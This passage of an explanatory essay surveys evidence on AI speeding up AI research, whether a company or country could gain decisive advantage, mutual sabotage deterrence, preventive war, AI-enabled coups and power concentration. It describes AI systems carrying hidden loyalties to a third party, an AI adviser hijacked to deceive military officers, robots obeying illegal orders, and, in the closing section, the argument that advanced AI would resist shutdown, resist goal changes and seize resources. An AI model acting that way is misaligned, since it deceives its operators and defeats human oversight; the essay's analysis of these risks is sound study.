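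In November, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, its models' pretraining loss on a test set taken from its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. The loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and then fell at a rate of 0.156 a year. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the later decline was 7.1 times as steep.

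In a footnote to *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI attributes this change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, although AI had made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. OpenAI does not read the change as the start of an explosion. An outside commentator, gw (2026), similarly suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, and may have applied two years of accumulated human research and unused compute at once in early 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports this concern but doubts it.

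Loss is an incomplete guide to capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Progress can also accelerate without a feedback loop. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which human researchers largely invented.

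METR's findings are therefore the best public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but a doubling of the pace is still small by the standards of Cotra's argument. At double the pace, a three-month lead is worth what a six-month lead used to be, whereas in the example at the beginning of this section the pace rose twelvefold.

The speed-up also hasn't visibly separated OpenAI and Anthropic, whose best public models were still close in capability in the autumn of 2026. But public comparisons leave out unreleased systems, so a developer could build up a considerable lead before any public test revealed it. METR learned of three unreleased systems at Anthropic that had finished training between July and October.

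### Forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, has repeatedly revised its forecasts. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, partly because it expected smaller speed-ups before full automation. Three months later, the group's forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By November, in the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the forecasters thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory, so their forecast does not independently support the evidence from inside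 the companies.

The researcher Ege Erdil disagrees. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and gave 2040 as the median date for full automation.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is sceptical because forecasters often extrapolate from the length of the tasks that AI can complete in tests, where a computer can mark the answers. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario had predicted. If research is as messy as other work, AI may become useful in research well before it can work unsupervised. According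 to METR, people at Anthropic still directed the research, though there were signs that AI would soon contribute more by itself.

### Ahead or dominant

A decisive strategic advantage would have to hold against governments as well as competitors. A developer could be eight times ahead of its competitors and still have to comply with a letter from the Commerce Department. Better software alone does not give a developer a decisive advantage, because governments have armies and control its electricity supply.

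MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a decade, ten times the normal pace. At that pace, a three-month lead equals two and a half years of ordinary progress. Armed forces with equipment two and a half years ahead of their rivals' would have an advantage, but they would be unlikely to conquer the world. At a hundred times the normal pace, the same lead would equal 25 years of progress, and it becomes much more plausible that the lead would be decisive.

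Even then, the leader would have to turn designs into working technology before the followers caught up. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to be fastest in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and slower where experiments are slow or expensive. A leader might find flaws in every rival's computer systems within days but need months to build and test a new weapon. A cyberattack is therefore the more plausible use of a short lead, unless the rivals' own AI had already fixed the flaws.

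A lead of a few months could become decisive if the feedback loop kept accelerating through many doublings on limited chips, the leader's discoveries and weights stayed secret, and the leader could use them to overcome its rivals' defences in that time. Its systems would also have to obey it, since otherwise the AI would hold the advantage rather than the company. These conditions affect one another. A very fast intelligence explosion would give spies less time to steal anything and governments less time to react, but a developer that keeps its best model secret gives up revenue that could pay for more compute.

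The leader would also have to avoid or survive government intervention. The US government's June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed a report about a public product, but officials might not hear about a model used only inside the company. If they found out, they might prefer to take the company over rather than shut it down, which would give the government the lead as well as an army. One reader of Cotra's essay thought partial or full nationalisation much more likely than a company overpowering the state.

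## Could one country outgrow or overpower the rest?

If the US government took over the country's leading AI developer, it would have the best AI as well as an army and about a quarter of world output. It might not need the army to dominate other countries. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that the country leading in AI could come to produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Davidson calls the argument speculative and leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

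### How a lead in output could grow

Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially. If two economies grow at the same rate, the ratio of their sizes stays constant, so an American economy eight times as large as the British one today would still be eight times as large in a century.

AI that could do all mental and physical work might change this. A country today can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. If machines did the work, a country could use its output to build more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output for building still more machines. The growth rate would then rise as the economy grew, a pattern known as superexponential growth. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

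A simple equation for such growth is

dY/dt = 0.1Y²,

where Y is output and t is time in years. The growth rate is 0.1Y, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The solution is

Y = Y₀/(1 − 0.1Y₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start. Two economies that start at 2 and 1 develop as follows.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
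| 2.5 | 4 | 1.33 | 75% |
| 4 | 10 | 1.67 | 86% |
| 4.9 | 100 | 1.96 | 98% |

If both had instead grown at a constant rate of 20% a year, they would stand at 5.3 and 2.7 after 4.9 years, and the larger would still have two-thirds of the total.

The table uses 0.1 and these starting sizes because they give round numbers, so it is not a forecast. The equation also breaks down at five years, when output becomes infinite. The growth it shows is extraordinarily fast, with the larger economy going from 50 to 100 in the table's last five weeks. Davidson thinks output would have to double at least every couple of years for one country to produce nearly everything, and finds it plausible that advanced technology could eventually double it in weeks.

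Like the follower in the model of AI research, the smaller economy follows the same growth path as the larger one, but five years later. The larger economy stays dominant only if something stops the smaller one from completing that growth.

### What would hold the leader back

The two economies in the example don't trade. Countries that trade share in one another's growth, so a large trading bloc can outgrow a single large country. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If the countries that produce the other 75% had the same AI and traded freely, they would outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

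Davidson thinks the United States could pass that mark because of its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The American share is already 25%, so it can't rise eightfold, but if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3 and the American share would reach 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

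No country makes everything it needs, however. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows about lithography before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of what remained, and if its economy doubled every year, it would make up the loss in about 19 months. Threatening a break might even win the leader trade terms that preserved its lead. But a country that gave up Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips could lose more than its suppliers did.

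Shortages of land, energy and raw materials could also slow the leader, because robots can build more robots but can't create more land or copper ore. If scarcity weakened the feedback until output, Y, grew at a rate proportional to Y rather than Y², the leader's share would stop rising. If there were a hard limit on output, the smaller economy would eventually catch up, just as a follower in AI research would if software reached its limits.

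Davidson takes most seriously the objection that technology spreads. A leader has to invent things, while followers can copy them, and copying helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for long periods. OpenAI made its o1 reasoning model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance improved with more computing. Followers can also buy a robot and take it apart to learn how it works.

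Trade would spread technology further, because AI is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and materials, and most of these are outside the United States. An American AI system might teach German workers to convert a German car plant to make robots. The plant and the robots would be in Germany, where the government could tax them. American AI companies would compete fiercely for such contracts.

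To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made Americans richer. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power might make that effort, or an alliance of democracies that wanted to leave authoritarian countries behind. American export controls on chips already do a little of what such an alliance would do.

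Members of an alliance might also fear one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and that this would be less of a problem for a single country because its government could stop regions from breaking away.

### Could a small country or a company do it?

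In an exchange with Davidson, one critic of the essay argued that even a small country could outgrow the rest with little effort if it had a six-month lead in an intelligence explosion and nobody attacked or blockaded it. Engineers normally need months or years to reverse-engineer a new machine. If the leader's technology were advancing a hundred times as fast as normal, a copy would be obsolete before it was finished.

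Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying too, and that it is easier to start from a finished product than from nothing. This helps followers only if they have AI nearly as good as the leader's, and their access to it depends on how the leader sells it. Two American companies in close competition might sell German firms as much help as those firms wanted, while a monopolist could block its systems from helping anyone copy its inventions.

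The two also disagreed about how fast industry would change. If AI research slowed years before robots transformed manufacturing, Germany would soon have AI almost as good as the leader's and plenty of time to catch up. If the stock of machines doubled every few months, the leader might own more than half of the world's useful machinery by the time Germany had comparable AI.

The critic's example of a small country was Israel, which could sell software and new drugs, buy minerals with the proceeds and convert its factories to make advanced robots. But the critic conceded that if Israel had 5% of the world's compute and the United States had more than ten times as much, the Americans would catch up quickly. A small country would need either a large share of the chips or rivals that were far behind in software.

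A company would find it easier than a country to refuse sales that help its competitors. Davidson thinks it unlikely that one company could outgrow the world, but "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. Before anyone broke that monopoly, it would also need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as machines and buildings, of which there is about $400 trillion worth. No company could buy that much. Suppose it acquired $1 trillion of factories that could build copies of themselves. After nine doublings, it would have

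$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion.

If the monopoly lasted another nine months, the number of factories would have to double every month to complete nine doublings in that time. Davidson had estimated that soon after AI could do all human work, each doubling would take about a year, so nine would take about nine years. Davidson later thought faster growth more plausible, because the company would have the much better AI produced by an intelligence explosion.

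Existing firms could slow the company down or demand a share of the proceeds. ASML, for example, could wait six months and work with the second-best AI developer instead. The critic answered that a superintelligent system could steal ASML's data, buy the firm or lure away its suppliers. A government would be harder to bypass, because it would almost certainly notice a company building an industrial base larger than its own country's.

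### First claims in space

The leading country could make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources that others could never take back. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country that captured most of the rest would have vastly more energy than everyone on Earth combined, so its rivals could never match its output, even if they had the same technology.

Much would depend on when countries made their claims. If the two economies in the example divided the solar system in proportion to output at the start, the smaller one would get a third. If they divided it after 4.9 years, the smaller one would get 2%, and it would still have 2% after its technology caught up. Dividing resources this way only preserves a lead, so a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the resources only if being first gave it some further advantage. Davidson doesn't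 settle whether it would.

The leader also might not be able to defend what it claimed. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim sovereignty in space, but no court could force out a country that did. Rivals could use force, which would probably work best early on, while the project still depended on a few launch sites and a small number of machines in orbit. Once self-copying factories had spread across the solar system, rivals would need comparable technology even to reach them. The leader might promise to respect other countries' territory on Earth, but those countries could not enforce the promise, so they would have good reason to act before the first launches.

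### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others. It might develop cyberweapons that its rivals couldn't defend against, or missile defences good enough that their nuclear weapons no longer deterred it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems likely to produce such power. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

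The sabotage would escalate in steps, each giving the other side a chance to back down. A state might start by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks, bomb data centres and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the ability to retaliate after an attack, MAIM requires a state to act before its rival succeeds, so it must be able to see how close the rival is.

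AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions whether countries can track each other's progress well enough to deter a bid for superintelligence. Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter just as much. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. They might also miss a real breakthrough.

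The evidence from 2026 supports these doubts. Estimates of the compute at Huawei's Horinger campus based on satellite images were uncertain by a factor of about four, and METR could not determine the pace of progress at Anthropic even from inside the company. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same judgement without that access.

States would also need a red line, a threshold that triggers sabotage. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that this is about as late as a rival could react. A developer could also approach the line gradually, automating a little more research each month, without giving its rivals a clear reason to act. An earlier threshold based on dangerous abilities would be hard to apply, because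 developers can't predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. Inspections would help, but MIRI argues that a state would have to threaten sabotage to obtain them, and without them it wouldn't know when a threat was justified.

Sabotage might not stop an AI project. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to one from before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. A threat of sabotage would not always be believable, either. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that in 2018 the United States reserved the option of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China would run an enormous risk by attacking an American AI project. Mutual sabotage would also require each project's security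 to be strong enough to keep a model from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for rival states to observe and sabotage the work, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025).

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that in most forecasts automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which is enough time to intervene. Data centres are so large and hot that developers can't easily move them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that vague red lines can work. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would provoke nuclear retaliation, and nobody has brought down its power grid. The comparison is not very reassuring, because a gradual increase in automated research is much harder to recognise than a blackout.

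Their best reply is that the race itself creates the danger. States would spy on, misjudge and attack one another's AI projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and agreed escalation steps might make this less chaotic. But the most useful parts of the proposal, such as inspections and regular talks about red lines, require states to cooperate while they are threatening each other. MIRI would prefer governments to set the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Both are easier to observe, but a red line there would also delay many of AI's benefits.

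### The temptation to strike first

Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI for themselves or to deny them to a rival. A rough calculation shows when the second motive would be strong. Let p be the chance that the rival will achieve dominance if left alone, s the chance that an attack would prevent this, L the loss from being dominated and W the cost of the war. An attack seems worthwhile if

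s × p × L > W.

If a government puts p at 20% and s at 50%, going to war makes sense only if it would lose less than a tenth as much from the war as from being dominated. It would probably lose far more than that in a war with a nuclear power. But p could rise quickly if spies reported that a rival had automated its research. A government that thought its rival was about to attack would also see less benefit in waiting, because it might have to fight the war anyway.

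*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) gives reasons for and against expecting a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States starting a nuclear war over what looks like ordinary commercial activity. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and governments might take that risk again if they had clear evidence that an intelligence explosion was under way in a rival country. The race also adds to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

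Some analysts also worry that AI could find a country's nuclear-armed submarines and mobile missile launchers, allowing an enemy to destroy them all at once. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Rendall and colleagues note that even unfounded fears could be dangerous, since a government that expected to lose its missiles might be quick to fire them in a crisis.

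In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. At least one American analyst has proposed that the United States consider striking Chinese data centres if China seemed likely to develop human-level AI first.

### Three ways to lose a race

Besides war, Rendall and colleagues describe two other risks. A country could race and lose, or people could lose control of the AI, in which case every country loses. Racing makes loss of control more likely because it leaves less time for alignment research, encourages secrecy and rewards developers who cut corners. The least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system by mistake, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

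The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that fear of misalignment is a reason to race, because a country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan requires China not to attack while it falls behind and Washington to slow down when it has the chance. They see little sign that the Trump administration would slow down. An American monopoly could also help a dictator in the United States.

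They doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. China has not shown the secrecy of a nuclear weapons programme, and they cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people and companies associated with the United States have promoted almost all the talk of such a race. American technology companies have an interest in promoting it because it helps them argue for looser regulation. But the evidence is mostly public, and a government that was racing would have good reason to hide that. China might also start racing if it believed that the United States was determined to win.

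Shared danger gives rivals some reason to cooperate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks such as misuse and misalignment to a game-theoretic model of the race, and these risks create possible conditions for cooperation. Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries share alignment methods, since none benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand whatever its adversaries' AI can do, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

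### Dominance, extinction or ordinary competition

Experts disagree about these dangers largely because they start from different assumptions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sorts their views into three doctrines: dominance, extinction and replacement. People who hold the replacement view expect AI to take over much of human work while states and companies keep competing much as they do now.

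| Question | Dominance | Extinction | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast will AI improve? | Superintelligence is likely within years | Superintelligence is likely within years | Usually more slowly, though some expect rapid progress |
| Can one actor get far ahead? | Yes, because AI research speeds itself up | Possibly, but the race makes disaster likelier | Not far enough to control the others |
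| Will people stay in control? | Yes, the first developer will | No | Yes |
| Who ends up with the power? | The first state or group to develop superintelligence | AI systems | States, companies and owners of capital |

Proponents of the dominance and extinction doctrines agree on most points about the technology, but disagree mainly about whether anyone will solve the alignment problem in time. Proponents of the replacement doctrine differ from both groups mainly in doubting that better AI will give anyone overwhelming power. Progress in 2026 has made the slower versions of the replacement view harder to defend, such as the claim that human-level AI is many decades away, but it has done little to settle the other disagreements. The study classes essays by Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under replacement even though both predicted rapid progress, because they described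 a world in which the political and economic order survives.

Many people hold parts of more than one doctrine. Amodei has also written that a temporary lead in AI could become a lasting advantage, which is part of the dominance doctrine, and has put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Davidson's argument doesn't fit neatly into one doctrine either. It starts with trade, investment and machines that replace workers, much as the replacement view does, but ends with one country producing nearly everything, even without superweapons.

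The disagreement is itself dangerous if governments are divided in the same way. Ó hÉigeartaigh has asked whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held vastly different beliefs about what the bombs could do. One government may see a rival's largest training run as the first step towards being subjugated, while the rival sees an ordinary commercial project. The rival would then have no reason to expect an attack, and might well see one as the start of an unprovoked war.

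## Who could turn superhuman AI into political control?

A country far ahead in AI would still contain millions of people with different views on what to do with its power. A president who wanted to rule it alone, or a company leader who wanted to overthrow its government, would normally need many of them to cooperate. Even dictators have always relied on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this need by doing those people's jobs. A handful of people, or even one person, might then be able to seize a state, including an established democracy.

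### Orders that people can refuse

Suppose a president orders the army to close the legislature, and the plan works only if 20 officers obey. If each officer has a 90% chance of obeying, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 obey is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of the officers, the chance rises to 0.9⁵, or 59%, even though the president hasn't persuaded anyone.

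Real officers do not decide independently. Each tries to guess what the others will do, because joining a failed coup can mean prison. Political scientists therefore often model coups as coordination games, as the online essay *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* explains. If an officer would gain g by joining a coup that succeeded and lose l by joining one that failed, joining pays only if the officer puts the chance of success above

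l/(g + l).

If the loss is four times the gain, the threshold is 80%. Soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but almost none in mature democracies. Forethought attributes that rarity to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and their expectation that other soldiers are loyal too. Such expectations would not restrain an army of machines loyal to one person.

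Civilians can also refuse to cooperate. Truthdig's *Global Lessons on Rebuilding American Democracy* describes research on thousands of businesses, unions, security forces and religious groups in dictatorships and weakening democracies since the Cold War. Opponents who relied only on courts, legislation and elections had about a 7.5% chance of stopping the decline of democracy, compared with about 53% when there was broad civil resistance. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of resistance, since people may protest more readily against a government that already looks weak. A strike also puts much less pressure on a ruler who can replace the strikers with machines.

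Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system as capable as a human expert. Each copy would work around the clock, about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The estimate assumes that each copy needs no more computation than a human brain, which may be far too optimistic or too cautious.

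Soldiers and factory workers would be harder to replace than officials, because their work is physical. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could cut this to below $1, but robots need considerable technical progress before they can do every human job. But a plotter would not have to automate a whole army, because a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

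People might also lose this check without any coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because they need people's participation, and that this reason weakens as machines take over the work.

### How a few people could command the machines

Obedient machines threaten democracy only if they obey the wrong people. The simplest way this could happen is for a leader to openly insist on systems that follow the leader's own orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a hostile power hurries to buy robot soldiers, and the president, as commander-in-chief, wants them to obey presidential orders. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president but don't specify which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.

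This scenario doesn't require anyone to plan a coup. The president has a legitimate claim to command the army, and the generals have good reasons to hurry. It is also hard to specify what the robots should do instead, because in a constitutional crisis a court and a president may each accuse the other of breaking the law. A robot that always sides with the president could help carry out a coup, but many people would be just as uneasy about a robot that decided for itself which orders were lawful. Armies have so far avoided the problem by making human operators responsible for the legality of what their machines do, but this no longer works once the machines act without operators.

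Public scrutiny might prevent open loyalty to one person, so Forethought also considers hidden loyalties, in which an AI system secretly serves someone other than its operator. Forethought thinks that giving a prominent system such a loyalty without colleagues noticing would currently be very difficult, and that the deception that researchers have demonstrated so far is basic and easy to discover. The danger would grow if AI systems did most AI development, since fewer people could notice. Detection methods will also improve, but nobody knows whether they will keep up. Outside auditors would be at a particular disadvantage if the developer had much stronger AI than anyone else.

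The third possibility is that a few people have the strongest systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade, find legal loopholes, break into computers or design weapons. This would not require disloyal machines in the army or the civil service. If everyone had systems of similar quality, these uses would partly cancel out, because opponents could plan and defend themselves equally well.

Access to the best models could narrow within companies as well as between them. Many employees of a frontier developer can now use its newest models with few safeguards, and the public gets a more restricted version some months later. If AI replaced most of the developer's researchers, only a few senior people might still have a reason to use the best models. A chief executive could demand unmonitored access, citing productivity, and a head of state could demand it, citing national security. Forethought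 doubts that employees could prevent such access.

These dangers add to one another. A chief executive with an openly obedient AI workforce would have no human staff to object to a hidden loyalty in the next model. A president with exclusive use of a brilliant AI political adviser could ask it how to get personally loyal AI systems into the army.

These dangers all depend on AI far more capable than what existed when Forethought published the report in April 2025, and the first two also require governments and armies to rely heavily on AI. Armed forces may be more careful than the scenarios suggest, since generals don't want a president's robots or a supplier's software to replace them. But in 2026 the Pentagon insisted on using Claude for all lawful purposes, without restrictions set by the supplier.

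### A president, a chief executive, or both

A head of government starts with legal authority over the police, the army and the civil service. The leader rules through the people in these institutions, who are also the main obstacle to ruling alone. An elected leader could remove that obstacle gradually by dismantling checks from inside the political system, which political scientists call backsliding. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could have every opponent's tax returns examined and leave supporters' returns alone. Loyal AI systems could also replace the staff of bodies meant to restrain the leader, such as an electoral commission. Each change might be lawful, or nearly so, and none requires a robot army. Backsliding therefore probably needs less advanced AI than any other route, but it takes longer, which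 gives courts, voters and legislators time to respond.

The leader of an AI company, by contrast, has the best systems but no police, army or legal authority. The leader could make up for this by supplying the government with systems that remained loyal to the company. Cotra compares the result to a US government run entirely by "foreign double agents". The leader could also use a monopoly on the best AI to build a huge industrial base and then convert it to military use. In Forethought's scenario, the government tries to break up the company as a monopoly, and the chief executive's robot factories start producing weapons in response.

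A private army has always been slow to build and impossible to hide because it takes thousands of people. Automated factories would need far fewer people, but a government would probably still notice them long before they could threaten it. Anthropic complied with the order against Fable 5 within hours. A company would have to be much stronger or much better hidden to be able to refuse such an order.

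A president and the chief executive of an AI company would largely solve each other's problems if they worked together. The company could provide systems that obeyed the two of them, and the president could order the army to adopt those systems, classify the programme and keep regulators away. The government is the main obstacle for a company acting alone, but in this case it would protect the company. Such a partnership could begin innocently, as a national project to stay ahead of a rival country. A reader of Cotra's essay who expected governments to nationalise AI companies worried that the executive branch would then influence the aims that developers trained into their models.

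The partners would have reasons to distrust each other, though. The president could have the chief executive arrested once the systems were in place, and the chief executive could have set up the systems to ignore that order. Mutual suspicion has broken up many conspiracies and might break up this one before it did much harm, but it could also push each partner to seize power first.

Senior military officers could also attempt a coup. They already command soldiers, and a few of them might have access to cyber capabilities that the rest of the army lacked. Like past military plotters, they would have to convince other officers that the coup would succeed.

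### Control of information

Forethought notes that coups often succeed by creating the impression that nobody can stop them. An officer who will join a coup only if it seems to have an 80% chance of success may therefore change sides because of a message. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. The plotters gain control of it and use it to tell every officer at the same moment that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This can work even if no officer approves of the coup, as long as each believes that the others have accepted it.

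Hadshar describes this danger more broadly in her profile for 80,000 Hours, using the term "epistemic interference" for the erosion of most people's ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interests. She imagines an American company, Apex AI, that provides the computer systems and AI advisers for a council overseeing the country's AI. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its main competitor, but drops the plan when the council's economic models predict that it would let China overtake the United States. Citizens ask their own AI advisers about the merger, but most of these advisers are made by one of the two companies, and they argue persuasively that the merger is in the national interest. A few years later, the executives could seize control of the council but don't need to, because their systems already draft its proposals, evaluate them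 and decide what information its members receive.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described how a handful of people could in this way gain control of the important political decisions, by shaping other people's knowledge and even their ideological commitments. Such control would be harder to resist than a coup, which everyone notices at once, because a slightly slanted briefing looks much like an honest one.

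The evidence that AI could change people's minds on this scale is incomplete. According to *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, a British government study found that AI models were already more persuasive than expert canvassers in ordinary conversations. But persuading someone about a policy in a single chat is much easier than persuading a country to accept the loss of its democracy while journalists, relatives and rival politicians argue the opposite.

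Hiding dissent may be easier than changing opinions. Truthdig reports that many people obey authoritarian governments out of fear, habit or concern for their careers, so public support can conceal private opposition. Protest spreads when people see that others share their views, particularly people they know. A ruler who controlled social media feeds and AI assistants could keep discontented people from discovering that they were the majority. Communication between people who know each other would be harder to filter, and a country whose people used many independent AI systems would be harder to mislead than one whose people relied on only two. AI could also help citizens by making governments more transparent and making it easier to find out what large numbers of people want.

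Hadshar expects information control to work together with seizures of power and concentrated wealth. People who control a government or a leading company can influence what others learn, and people who don't know what is happening are less likely to stop the next seizure. The experts she spoke to disagreed about which of these mechanisms matters most.

### Putting a number on it

One of the few attempts to estimate these risks appeared in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026. The author, who posts under the name nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, put the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that its developers have solved the alignment problem. The chance without those assumptions is lower. If, for illustration, superintelligence had an 80% chance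 of arriving this century and alignment then had a 60% chance of being solved, the combined chance would be

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.23 ≈ 11%.

More than half of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8%, a low figure that nonplus attributes mainly to governments' ability to notice and stop a company that is growing too strong.

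The figures are the judgement of one person, nonplus, who gives wide ranges. Some are direct guesses, and the others come from a simple model whose inputs are more detailed guesses. The model can keep the guesses consistent with one another, but their accuracy still depends on nonplus's judgement.

Judging by the size of the routes, the total depends most on whether an autocracy could take the lead in AI and whether a democratic leader and a company could combine without anyone stopping them. An autocracy would probably find it hard to take the lead in the next few years, since Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI compute, but the forecast covers the rest of the century. The 8% figure for a company acting alone depends heavily on how well governments watch companies. If a government were twice as likely to miss or fail to stop a dangerous company, and nothing else changed,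 that figure would rise to 16% and the total to about 31%.

The estimate's limit of 25 people also excludes a ruling party whose 300 leading members shared control of the future, although nearly everyone else would have lost just as much. The estimate is therefore too narrow to use as the probability of extreme power concentration in general.

### Why an AI system might seek power itself

If developers have not solved alignment, the systems might take power for themselves, even if nobody gave them a desire to rule. The classic argument for expecting this is Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which argued that a sufficiently advanced system with almost any goal would tend to protect itself, acquire resources and resist changes to its goal, unless its designers took special care to prevent this. Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot. If its only goal is to win at chess,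 it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could then win no games, and to obtain more computers, whoever owns them, because they would let it search more moves.

Bostrom later called this idea instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals would converge on some of the same means. A system designed to cure diseases and one designed to raise a company's share price could both use money, electricity and computing power. Bostrom combined this idea with a second claim, that a highly intelligent system could in principle have almost any final goal. If both claims are right, intelligence alone doesn't ensure that a system's goals will be harmless, and many goals that look harmless would still lead the system to compete with people for resources.

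Many goals need few resources. A system whose goal is to make a million paper clips could make them and stop. Bostrom answered that it might never be completely certain it had made a million, so it could keep using resources to recount them. His argument applies to a system that would use any amount of resources to become slightly more certain. But most people who want a million paper clips would stop checking much sooner, and a developer could try to train a system to do the same.

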